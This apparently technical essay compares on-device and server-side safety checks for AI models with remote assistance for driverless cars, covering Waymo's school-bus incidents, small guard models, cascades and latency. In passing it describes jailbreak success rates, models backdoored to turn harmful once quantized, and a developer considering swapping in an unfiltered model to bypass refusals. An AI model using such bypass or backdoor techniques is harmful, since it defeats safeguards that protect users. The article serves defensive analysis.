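The permissive setting applies only when the model returns plain text. In August 2026 a developer building an app about snooker found that the default filters blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", which names a professional player. The permissive setting fixed this for plain text. But the app needed structured output, in which the model fills in labelled fields such as name and nationality, and the filters still blocked that, as the developer explained in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. *Safety and Best Practices* suggests having the model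 write the structured data as plain text, which the app then converts. If that works reliably, the restriction mainly makes extra work for honest developers.

Server models can have this problem too. In the same thread as the camping complaint, a developer using Apple's server model on iOS 27 reported frequent blocks on harmless song analysis and different results for identical requests. Local filters have their own weakness because a developer can easily replace the model they protect. One contributor was building an app for many kinds of content and tested it on a personal journal, where a passage about a violent crime against a friend triggered the filter. The contributor considered switching to a downloaded model whenever Apple's refused, and that model might have no filter.

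## The case for dividing checks between device and server

Some designers divide safety checks between device and server because each can perform checks that the other cannot. A phone can examine a picture before it is encrypted, while a server can compare the behaviour of thousands of accounts. Wang and colleagues describe language-model systems of this kind, in which a small local model removes personal details from a prompt before a large server model answers it. Driverless-car companies have taken this division furthest, through remote assistance.

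Designers who divide checks between the device and the server need a principle for deciding which checks run where, and they have to decide what happens when the two disagree.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that for many functions in a computer network, such as guarding against errors, only the programs at the two ends of a connection can do the job completely and correctly. Only those programs have the necessary information about what the application needs. A partial version inside the network can improve performance, but it can't replace the check at the ends.

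Saltzer and colleagues' main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network might damage the data on the way, but so might a faulty disk, a bug in the copying software or a brief memory error. Even a perfectly reliable network would remove only the first of these threats, so the program would still need a final check. In their solution, the receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the contents of the whole file. The sender compares this with the original's checksum, which catches damage wherever it happened, and sends the file again if the two differ.

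A failure at MIT showed what can happen without an end-to-end check. The network checked data on every hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this made their transfers reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

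Checks along the way can still save a lot of work. If a network loses one message in 100, a file made of 100 messages arrives whole only about 37 per cent of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages almost never does. Repairing most losses inside the network avoids resending the whole file repeatedly. Similarly, a filter on a phone that stops most abusive prompts can be worth having even if it misses some, as long as the server doesn't assume the rest are safe.

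### What counts as an end

It is sometimes unclear where the ends are. Saltzer and colleagues compare a live phone call with a recorded voice message, which use the same data differently. During a call, a delay is worse than a lost fragment of speech, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat what was lost. Someone playing a recording can't ask, but a short delay in storing it does no harm, so error correction inside the network becomes more useful.

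In a chat, where a check should run depends on whom it is meant to protect. Apple's nudity warnings are for a child who is about to see or send a picture, so they belong on the child's phone. If a company wants to stop its model from explaining how to make a weapon, the user may be the attacker, and the user controls the phone. The deciding check should therefore run on the company's server just before the answer leaves, because that is the last point the company controls.

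The 1984 paper is mostly about accidents, but it also considers endpoints that can't be trusted. An application should encrypt its own messages, because only then does it control the keys. The network may also encrypt all traffic, to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately leaking information. The two kinds of encryption have different purposes, and neither can fully replace the other. The same is true of a warning that helps a phone's owner and a filter that restrains the owner.

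In the end-to-end argument, the endpoint for a car is the vehicle itself at the moment it moves, so the final collision check belongs on board. Only the car can compare a planned path with what its sensors detect as it sets off. A remote assistant sees the road through a video link with a slight delay, during which a cyclist may have appeared. But this doesn't mean the car is best at interpreting a scene, such as working out whether a row of cones closes one lane or the whole road.

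### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers who build aircraft and other safety-critical machines use a more specific pattern for combining two controllers, called the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) starts from the problem that complex software often performs better than simple software, but nobody can prove that it always behaves safely. In Simplex, the complex controller normally runs the machine, but a monitor can switch control to a simple controller that engineers have verified.

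Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. A fast, unverified program must sort the list through a small verified tool that can rearrange items but can't add, change or delete them. The tool then checks that the result is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The final answer is always correct and usually fast, even if a person does the unverified sorting.

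A moving machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a given steering command is correct. The monitor therefore applies a weaker test, rejecting any command that might make the machine unstable and allowing all others. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

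Engineers also call this approach runtime assurance, because the checks happen while the system runs. It works only if faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, and if the simple part acts in time. Both conditions are easier to meet with hardware on the device. A controller at the other end of a mobile connection can't be guaranteed to act within a tenth of a second.

The simple part can be hard to build. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), which concerns cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machinery), drops the requirement that engineers verify the backup controller in advance and relies on checks at run time instead. Language is even harder to handle, because nobody has a formula for a harmful answer as engineers do for instability. A phone can reliably enforce a rule that an assistant must get confirmation before paying for anything, but it can't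 enforce a rule against bad medical advice nearly as well. Simplex is therefore a much better model for checking actions than for checking what a text means.

Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. For example, a patient may press a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to keep the dose safe however often they press it. Driverless-car companies similarly describe their remote staff as people whose advice the car may refuse.

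### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about the remote staff who assist their vehicles. The companies' replies describe much the same division of work. The vehicle's software does the driving, including all emergency braking and swerving, and remote staff supply context when the vehicle requests it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that meets an unusual road closure. The truck is designed to make itself safe if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

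According to Motional's reply, a car that meets unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area stops and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent there can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again as it carries out the manoeuvre and doesn't proceed if something is in the way.

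The division of work between car and remote support shifts as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6 per cent, which Motional credits to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These are shares, not counts, so they don't show whether the cars need less help overall.

Waymo's cars send a request to remote agents when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could confidently proceed without help. Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before an agent answers. Agents take requests from a shared queue rather than watching particular cars, and the requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or over 40 vehicles per agent, so the arrangement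 depends on requests being short and fairly rare.

May Mobility's remote staff can approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, which it wouldn't do alone. The company says the vehicle must still validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Waymo points to a video in which a car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Zoox says its vehicles wouldn't act on dangerous guidance even if the remote person was looking at out-of-date images.

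Tesla lets its remote operators do more than advise. As a last resort, they can drive a car directly to move it out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car's software then limits them to 10 mph. That limit is a Simplex-style check, since the car can enforce it without understanding the scene. But a car can still hurt somebody at 10 mph, so Tesla relies more heavily on the operator's judgement and on the connection. Waymo has a narrower tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

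A collision in Santa Monica shows the usual division of work, in which the car handles what can't wait and a remote person helps afterwards. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that a Waymo car struck a student on foot, kept braking and stopped almost immediately. A human agent in Michigan then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

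*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo said it tests every software release to check that its cars reject unsafe paths, but gave no results. The public evidence for these assurances is therefore mostly the companies' own descriptions of their designs.

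### The school bus in Austin

An NTSB investigation (HWY26FH007) tests that assurance. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and remain stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

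Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines can't explain this case, because the agent was in Michigan. The NTSB hasn't published what the agent could see.

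The car had correctly stopped, but it drove on after its software received a wrong answer. The law makes drivers wait because a child may step out suddenly, so a clear path isn't enough, even if the car would still have braked for a child in its path. Waymo could argue that it would have, and the findings don't contradict that. The car is supposed to be able to reject unsafe advice, but it evidently didn't reject this advice. That ability may cover only dangers the car can detect for itself, which is much narrower protection than the companies' assurances suggest.

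Waymo's cars had already passed school buses because of a fault in their own software, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

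The local check failed in the autumn because the car's software wrongly determined that it should move. In January the car requested a remote check, which returned the wrong answer. A remote check that runs only on request can't catch an error when the car's software doesn't register any uncertainty. When the software correctly registers uncertainty and requests a check, a wrong answer can make matters worse.

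The violations continued after the update. The NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet established the causes, so the number of these incidents that involved a remote assistant is unknown.

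Much of the evidence came from outside Waymo's system, from cameras on Austin's school buses that record vehicles passing them illegally. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that these cameras are the main reason most reports come from Austin. Before the NTSB released its findings, Koopman also roughly estimated that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

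Koopman suggests that Waymo could also have suspended service while school buses were running, or used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from them. The Austin school district had asked for the suspension, and Waymo refused. Bus tracking would be a better use of a server than a hurried second look at the same bus, because it adds information that the car doesn't have.

### Who gets the last word

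Waymo's car would have behaved correctly if either the car or the remote agent had been able to require it to wait. Because the car was uncertain, it would have stayed still until the stop arms folded away, whatever the agent said. This would have caused a short delay.

That rule shouldn't apply in every situation, though. If a car always stops when it is uncertain, whatever the remote staff advise, it gets stuck and they can't free it. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the film computer that refuses an astronaut's order. Smith speculated that during the San Francisco power cut, the cars may have been unable to accept anything the remote staff could recommend. Waymo later attributed the problem to a backlog of requests, so this may not have happened there, but any car that can refuse advice carries the risk.

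The sensible rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. Waiting behind a stopped school bus does little harm because the bus soon leaves, but waiting in front of a fire engine can do serious harm. A designer could let remote staff overrule the car when it stops at a dead traffic light but not when it stops for a school bus, at least until the car's sensors show that the bus's lights are off.

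### How the errors of two checks combine

Suppose, for illustration, that a check on the device misses 20 per cent of harmful items and wrongly flags 8.4 per cent of harmless ones, while a check on the server misses 5 per cent and wrongly flags 4 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. The table gives the results for 1,000 harmful items and 1,000 harmless ones when both checks examine everything.

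| Rule | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 10 | 121 |
| The server's verdict replaces the device's | 50 | 40 |
| Both checks must agree to block | 240 | 3 |

If either check can block, a harmful item gets through only when both miss it. The device misses 200 of the 1,000, and the server misses 5 per cent of those, which leaves 10, or 1 per cent. False alarms also increase, because a harmless item now has to pass both checks. The chance of that is 0.916 × 0.96, or about 88 per cent, so the pair blocks about 12 per cent of harmless items.

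If the server's verdict always overrides the device's, the device's check has no effect on the final decision. The school-bus case was similar, although the car deferred only after sending a query. The car was right to be cautious, but the answer it received overrode that caution.

The 1 per cent result depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If the device also misses every item that the server misses, the pair lets through 50 harmful items, or 5 per cent, the same as the server alone. The extra check then prevents no harm and still blocks some harmless items. Overlapping false alarms, however, reduce the number of harmless items blocked. If the device wrongly flags everything that the server wrongly flags, the pair blocks 84 harmless items instead of 121.

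Two real checks probably miss some, but not all, of the same harmful items. Two guard models trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same disguised requests, and an attacker will look for a disguise that beats both. A picture classifier on a phone and a server monitor that counts complaints about an account use different evidence, so their misses should overlap less. The only way to measure the overlap is to run both checks on the same harmful items and count how many get past both. Multiplying two published miss rates probably gives too low a figure.

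### When the device passes on only doubtful cases

Running both checks on everything costs money and gives up the privacy of checking locally. Many designers therefore prefer a cascade, in which the device checks everything first and sends only the doubtful cases to the server.

Suppose the device correctly blocks 800 of the original 1,000 harmful items. Of the 200 it would miss by itself, it confidently rates 120 safe and rates the other 80 doubtful. The server reviews the 80 and misses 4. The cascade therefore lets through 124 harmful items, or 12.4 per cent, compared with 10 items when the server reviews everything. Even a perfect server could not catch the 120 items rated safe, because it never receives them.

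DoorDash's filter missed some abusive abbreviations and didn't pass them to the second model, so a better second model wouldn't have caught them. To reduce such misses in a split system, the designer has to improve the device's check or make it send more cases to the server.

If the device acts on its confident decisions without consulting the server, the stronger model there cannot correct the mistakes among them. When the device blocks a harmless message, the user at least notices and can complain, but nobody may notice when it lets a harmful one through. Sending the server a small random sample of the cases that the device rated as clear would show how often this happens, but on a phone it would mean uploading messages that users expected to stay there.

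## How well a check small enough for a phone can judge

A cascade that begins on the phone depends heavily on how well the phone's guard model judges. Most of the top-scoring guard models have 7 billion parameters or more, which is too many for most phones.

*Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on models for phones, estimates that an app can reliably use only about 2 GB of memory on a phone with 8 GB. If an app uses too much, the phone may shut it down. Waiting for phones with more memory may not help, because memory is expensive and Google gave the Pixel 11 Pro less of it than the Pixel 10 Pro.

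The guard also has to share this space with the model it protects. At 4 bits per parameter, a main model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 GB, which leaves room for a guard with roughly 1 billion. A guard with 8 billion would need about 4 GB by itself.

### Meta's 440-megabyte guard

Meta built a safety check small enough for a phone. It is old by the field's standards, but *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes each step Meta took to shrink it. Meta started with Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model that takes up 2.8 GB on a phone.

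They first pruned the model by measuring how much each of its 16 layers changed the data passing through and removing the four that changed it least. They also removed the least active units in the remaining layers. This pruning reduced the model to 2.1 GB.

The team then quantized the model, storing most weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Each weight could take only 16 different values, with a shared scaling factor for every group of 256 weights. Rounding this coarse introduces errors, so the team applied it during training, which let the model adapt. The model shrank to 0.9 GB, and then to 0.5 GB when the team also rounded the table that turns tokens into numbers.

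The third step works only for a guard. A general model scores 128,000 possible tokens each time it writes one. A guard needs only 20 of them: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers of 14 hazard categories and a few separators. Deleting the rest from the output layer cut it from 263 million parameters to about 41,000 and brought the whole model down to 440 MB.

To recover lost quality, the team trained the small model to match the probabilities as well as the verdicts of a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters. This distillation raised the F1 score by 1.3 points compared with ordinary training.

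F1 combines precision, the share of a check's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful items it catches (100 per cent minus the miss rate). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a check with 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall has an F1 of about 0.85.

On Meta's internal test in English, the compressed guard had an F1 of 0.904 and a false positive rate of 8.4 per cent, compared with 0.939 and 4.0 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B. In Hindi, the compressed guard had 0.782 and 10.4 per cent, compared with 0.871 and 5.0 per cent for the 8B model. The table shows the false positive rates as mistakes per 10,000 harmless prompts and adds the uncompressed 1B guard.

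| Language | F1, 8B | F1, 1B | F1, compressed 1B | Wrongly flagged, 8B | Wrongly flagged, 1B | Wrongly flagged, compressed 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 400 | 900 | 840 |
| French | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.873 | 360 | 120 | 720 |
| German | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.847 | 320 | 600 | 1,350 |
| Hindi | 0.871 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 500 | 880 | 1,040 |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 230 | 840 | 840 |

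In English, compression did no measurable harm, but using a 1B model in the first place more than doubles the number of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. In other languages, compression itself increased these false alarms, more than doubling them in German and multiplying them by six in French.

Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed guard equals or beats the uncompressed one on F1 in five of eight languages other than English, but by their own figures it does so in only four. Its false positive rate isn't lower in any of the eight. F1 can also hide a change in strictness. In Italian, the compressed guard has a higher F1 than the 8B model (0.897 against 0.873) although it wrongly flags almost three times as many harmless prompts.

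### Putting the guard inside the main model

Even a small guard means running two models for every answer. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, measured this overhead and looked for a way to avoid it in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*. They quantized four small language models to 4 bits and sent them 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test. Their safety score is the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 8B rated safe.

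A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 71 per cent alone and 99 per cent with Llama Guard 3 1B checking its answers. But the guard raised the computing needed per token from 2.15 billion operations to 4.60 billion and roughly doubled the memory needed. The relative increase is smaller for a larger main model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the same guard increased the computing by 39 per cent.

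The researchers describe the model and its guard as a single system. Let *x* be the user's prompt, *y* the main model's draft answer and *r* the response that the user receives:

p(r | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) × [ p(safe | x, y) × 1(r = y) + p(unsafe | x, y) × 1(r = refusal) ]

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all possible drafts. So the main model samples a draft from its usual distribution, and the user receives it with the probability that the guard assigns to "safe". Otherwise, the user gets a fixed refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter."

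The aim is for the main model to respond the same way without the guard as it does with it. A written instruction reaches a language model as a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. A soft prompt is also a series of vectors, but their values are learned in training and needn't correspond to any words. Alfarra and colleagues placed 100 such vectors before every user prompt and left the model's weights unchanged.

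For each of 10,000 training prompts, the main model drafted an answer and the guard estimated how likely it was to be safe. The training then penalised the soft-prompted model if its probability of giving the draft was below the guard's probability for "safe", or if its probability of refusing was below the guard's probability for "unsafe". The guard labelled the prompts, so no person had to.

This method comes with a mathematical guarantee based on total variation distance, which measures how differently two systems spread their probability over all possible responses. If the distance between the original system and its imitation is D, their average results on any measure that runs from −1 to 1 can differ by at most 2D. The guarantee is useful only if training makes D small, and even a perfect imitation would repeat the guard's mistakes.

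The imitation recovered much of the benefit. It improved safety by 20 per cent on two of the models and used less than 10 per cent more computing and less than 1 per cent more memory. The 1B model needed 2.35 billion operations per token. The same training gave smaller gains when applied to two other common ways of adapting a model: small added weight matrices and steering vectors.

The gain was smaller on a collection of 500 jailbreak prompts, at a little over 5 per cent. The 3B model's safety score against one well-known jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", rose from 37 to 77 per cent, but nearly a quarter of the attacks still produced an unsafe answer.

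The 3B model also became somewhat less useful. In tests run on a phone, its score fell from 52.5 to 48.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 68.9 to 65.4 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

The unmodified 3B model refused 27 per cent of 2,000 harmless prompts, while the guarded system and the soft-prompted model each refused about 36 per cent. These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the prompts came from a dataset about harmful content. A variant trained with a different loss function refused 85 per cent but had similar safety scores, so it would have looked equally good on safety scores alone.

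One of the study's examples of success could be counted as a false positive. A user asks how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago, and the soft-prompted model declines to discuss illegal activities, even though the user may be asking about internet history.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the guard used to train the soft prompts and the model used to score the results are both versions of Llama Guard 3, so they may make the same mistakes. An appendix gives scores from Granite Guardian, a guard model from a different family. It rated 92.25 per cent of the unmodified 1B model's responses safe, and 98.25 per cent with the soft prompt. That is still an improvement, but of only 6 percentage points, and the original problem looks much smaller. Granite Guardian's score implies that 31 of the unmodified model's 400 responses were unsafe, while Llama Guard 3's implies 116. Without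 human labels it is hard to know which is more accurate.

Distillation also removes the separate check. A separate guard can stop a bad answer after a jailbreak has worked on the main model, but a soft prompt works only through that model, much like refusal training. Alfarra and colleagues argue that having fewer components gives attackers fewer targets. They also expect that a strong attacker with access to the model's parameters could defeat the soft prompt, and they suggest combining it with a lightweight monitor. The soft prompt is a good choice for a phone that can't hold two models, but if a 440 MB guard fits, keeping the guard seems wiser.

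### Safety lost through compression

The main model may become less safe when developers shrink it for a phone. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to seven small quantized models running on phones. Three of the models (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5) answered more than 80 per cent of the requests, even without a jailbreak.

The researchers connect this to quantization and cite earlier work in which compressed models produced more toxic text and were easier to attack. Their experiment compared the phone models with and without a filter but didn't include uncompressed versions. Some of these models may have had little refusal training even before compression.

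Attackers can also exploit compression. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues showed that someone could publish a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantized. Tests of the original model would not reveal this, so a developer needs to test the exact version that phones will run.

Nakka and colleagues built a filter that checks each prompt before the main model receives it. It has 15 million parameters and takes about 135 milliseconds on a phone. They report that it prevented at least 87 per cent of unsafe responses on average. It classified 94 per cent of the test prompts correctly, second only to Google's ShieldGemma and ahead of several Llama Guard models more than 100 times its size.

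That ranking deserves little weight because both test sets consisted entirely of harmful requests, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 100 per cent. The team measured the filter's false positive rate of 2.9 per cent on its own dataset, part of which it had also used to train the filter. A fair comparison with larger guards would need harmless prompts that none of the models had been trained on.

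### Legal questions that look like crimes

Harmless prompts that contain alarming words are particularly difficult for guards to judge. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) studied dual-use requests, which both an honest person and a wrongdoer might make. It used Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under Article 105 of the Criminal Law. Someone who asks this may well be trying to obey the law.

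A guard with 322 million parameters wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions, or 35.7 per cent. After training on similar questions, it wrongly flagged only one, or 0.42 per cent, and its miss rate fell from 15.4 to 1.6 per cent. Because the test had so few harmless questions, the true false positive rate after training could plausibly be as high as 2.3 per cent, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

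Small size didn't cause the false alarms. Chen also tested a model with 8 billion parameters, which wrongly flagged 90 per cent of the harmless questions before training and none afterwards. That model encodes the question and the safety rule separately, so it can't easily relate the words in one to those in the other.

The specialised training lowered the small guard's accuracy on a general Chinese safety test from 60.3 to 56.8 per cent, partly because the guard became worse at recognising offensive language. When Chen mixed 458 general examples into the training, accuracy rose to 65 per cent. But about two thirds of the test's questions were harmless, so a program that labelled everything safe would have scored 67 per cent.

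A guard like this could suit a legal advice app, where most questions resemble its training data, but it would be a poor choice for checking everything on a phone. Chen ran it on a Huawei server chip, so its speed on a phone is unknown.

### Small and large guards on the same tests

Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, compared guards of very different sizes on the same prompts. They trained several small models to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B, then tested all of them on harmful prompts in seven categories and 600 harmless prompts, many of which superficially resembled harmful ones.

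| Model | Parameters | F1 on a standard set of harmful prompts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.556 | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.545 | 11.5% |
| Small language model | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 20.7% |
| Formula based on word and letter patterns | – | 0.529 | 25.2% |

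The F1 scores are low because a model had to name the right category as well as detect the harm. They are also a poor measure of false alarms, since this set contained no harmless prompts. A simple formula based on word patterns could therefore come third even though it wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts in another set.

The false positive rates are more informative. Llama Guard 3 1B made more than twice as many false alarms as the 8B version, as it did in Meta's English test. Microsoft's engineers also found more false alarms from the 1B model, though it missed fewer harmful prompts. But the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a false positive rate no higher than its teacher's. Cruz Filho and colleagues suggest that it learned a sharper boundary from training data that was about two thirds harmless, though they didn't test that explanation.

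All these guards missed many harmful prompts. The 8B guard failed to flag 26 per cent of them at all, the 0.5B model 29 per cent and DistilBERT 23 per cent. When the team prepared the 0.5B model for ordinary computers by storing it with 8 bits per weight, its F1 fell from 0.503 to 0.467, a bigger drop than the gap between the two Llama Guards.

Newer small guards come closer to the best large ones. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that assigns all its labels in one pass, whereas most large guards generate their verdicts token by token. Its average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7 out of 100, compared with 89.4 for the best other guard, which has 7 billion parameters. On four sets of model responses, it averaged 82.7, compared with 84.1 for the best guard. Both of its averages were higher than those of a 12-billion-parameter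 Llama Guard and a 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma.

GLiGuard's result for responses looks stronger than it is because it scored 14 points higher than any rival on one of the four sets. On the other three it averages 82, while the two best large guards average between 88 and 89. Its worst result was on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words. It scored 74.3 there, against 94.7 for the best model. Zaratiana and colleagues list this sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the unsolved problems.

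Guards from different companies differ in training as well as size, so comparing two sizes of the same guard shows the effect of size more clearly. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) does this in several languages for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. In Qwen3Guard's strict setting, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 84.1 on prompts and 79.1 on responses, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version had 79.3 and 77.3. In the same test, the paper reports 80.8 and 80.7 for its own 0.6B guard and 57.3 and 70.8 for Llama Guard 3 8B. A good recent guard can therefore beat one that is 13 times larger and two years older.

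Studies differ on how much a guard's size matters within a model family. *UniGuard* (2026) reports only marginal improvements when its guard grows from 0.6 billion parameters to 4 or 8 billion. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, found that larger versions consistently detected more. Training methods may explain part of the difference, since UniGuard's teaches a guard to handle unfamiliar formats.

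Without specialised training, small models do much worse. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) gave general-purpose Llama models a few examples and asked them to sort unsafe content into categories such as self-harm and violence. Accuracy was 49 per cent with 3 billion parameters, 67 per cent with 8 billion and 74 per cent with 70 billion. An app developer therefore can't expect a phone's general assistant model to also work well as a safety check.

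Based on these comparisons, a well-trained guard model with under 1 billion parameters probably scores roughly 1 to 5 F1 points lower on ordinary text than a good one with 4 to 8 billion. The gap can be much larger on harmless text that sounds dangerous, and compressing the model can widen it.

Small models have more trouble judging pictures, sound and video. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested guards on mixed media and combined their safety, usefulness and reliability into a score out of 100. A general model with 3 billion parameters scored 32 and one with 5.6 billion scored 46, while the best, with 311 billion, scored 92. A specialised guard with 7 billion parameters scored 86 overall but 67 for safety alone, where a 30-billion-parameter model scored 87. Specialised training evidently helps here too, but even a 7-billion-parameter model is too large for most phones.

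A guard for an assistant that operates a phone's apps may have to interpret what is on the screen. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a compact guard that does this by examining a screenshot together with the last three steps. The guard ran on a recent phone chip using 4-bit or 8-bit weights. A phone can evidently run a guard that processes images, although moderating mixed media in general is still much harder than recognising a limited set of risky actions.

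Some developers now plan for a small guard and a larger one to work together, which fits the evidence on size fairly well. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) assigns its 0.8-billion-parameter guard to the first check of every request, including on local devices. A 4-billion-parameter version on a server reviews borderline cases and catches more of the ambiguous or deliberately disguised prompts.

### Judgements that need current facts

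Judging some hazards requires facts that a guard may not have. Fedorov and colleagues name defamation, intellectual property and elections as such hazards for their small model. A statement that a mayor took bribes may be defamatory if it is false, but may be ordinary news if a court convicted the mayor last week. A guard whose training ended last year can't distinguish these cases from the text alone, or determine whether a stated deadline for voter registration is still correct.

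A larger guard model contains more information about the past, but that information also stops when its training ends. In tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 1B scored a higher F1 than the 8B version on a combined category of hate speech and defamation (0.634 against 0.513). They left out elections because the standard for that category was still changing.

Guard models of every size were poor at detecting harmful medical, legal or financial advice. On the full set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about 14 per cent of these items. Bad advice often looks just like good advice to a reader who doesn't know the subject. Cruz Filho and colleagues mostly blame their own definition of the category, which overlapped with advice on committing crimes, so a clearer definition might improve the result.

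A server has an advantage with current facts if it can search an up-to-date source before deciding. Moving the same guard to a data centre without adding search would not help. A phone with a connection could search too, and a company could regularly send it a short list of facts, such as registration deadlines. Such a list can cover a few hundred deadlines, but not all the claims people might make about mayors.

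## How much delay a remote check adds

A phone that consults a server has to wait for the answer. Its request crosses the network and may queue for a free processor or person, who then has to reach a verdict and send it back:

total delay = network time out + queueing + computation or human response + network time back

The main source of delay in a remote check differs between systems. With a small guard model on a fast server, the network usually adds more delay than the model does. With a large model that writes out its reasoning, computation causes most of the delay. When a person has to answer, their response usually takes longest, unless the request also has to wait in a queue.

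Queueing delay is the hardest part to predict because it rises steeply as workers approach full capacity. If requests arrive at random and one worker handles them all, a standard formula gives the average wait as s × u ÷ (1 − u), where s is the average time per request and u is the share of time the worker is busy. For requests that take 10 seconds, the average wait is 10 seconds when the worker is busy half the time, 90 seconds at 90 per cent and over 8 minutes at 98 per cent. Workers who share a queue, as Waymo's remote agents do, can be much busier before waits become long. But their waits also rise steeply near full capacity, as they did when San Francisco's traffic signals failed.

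### A slow phone and a fast server

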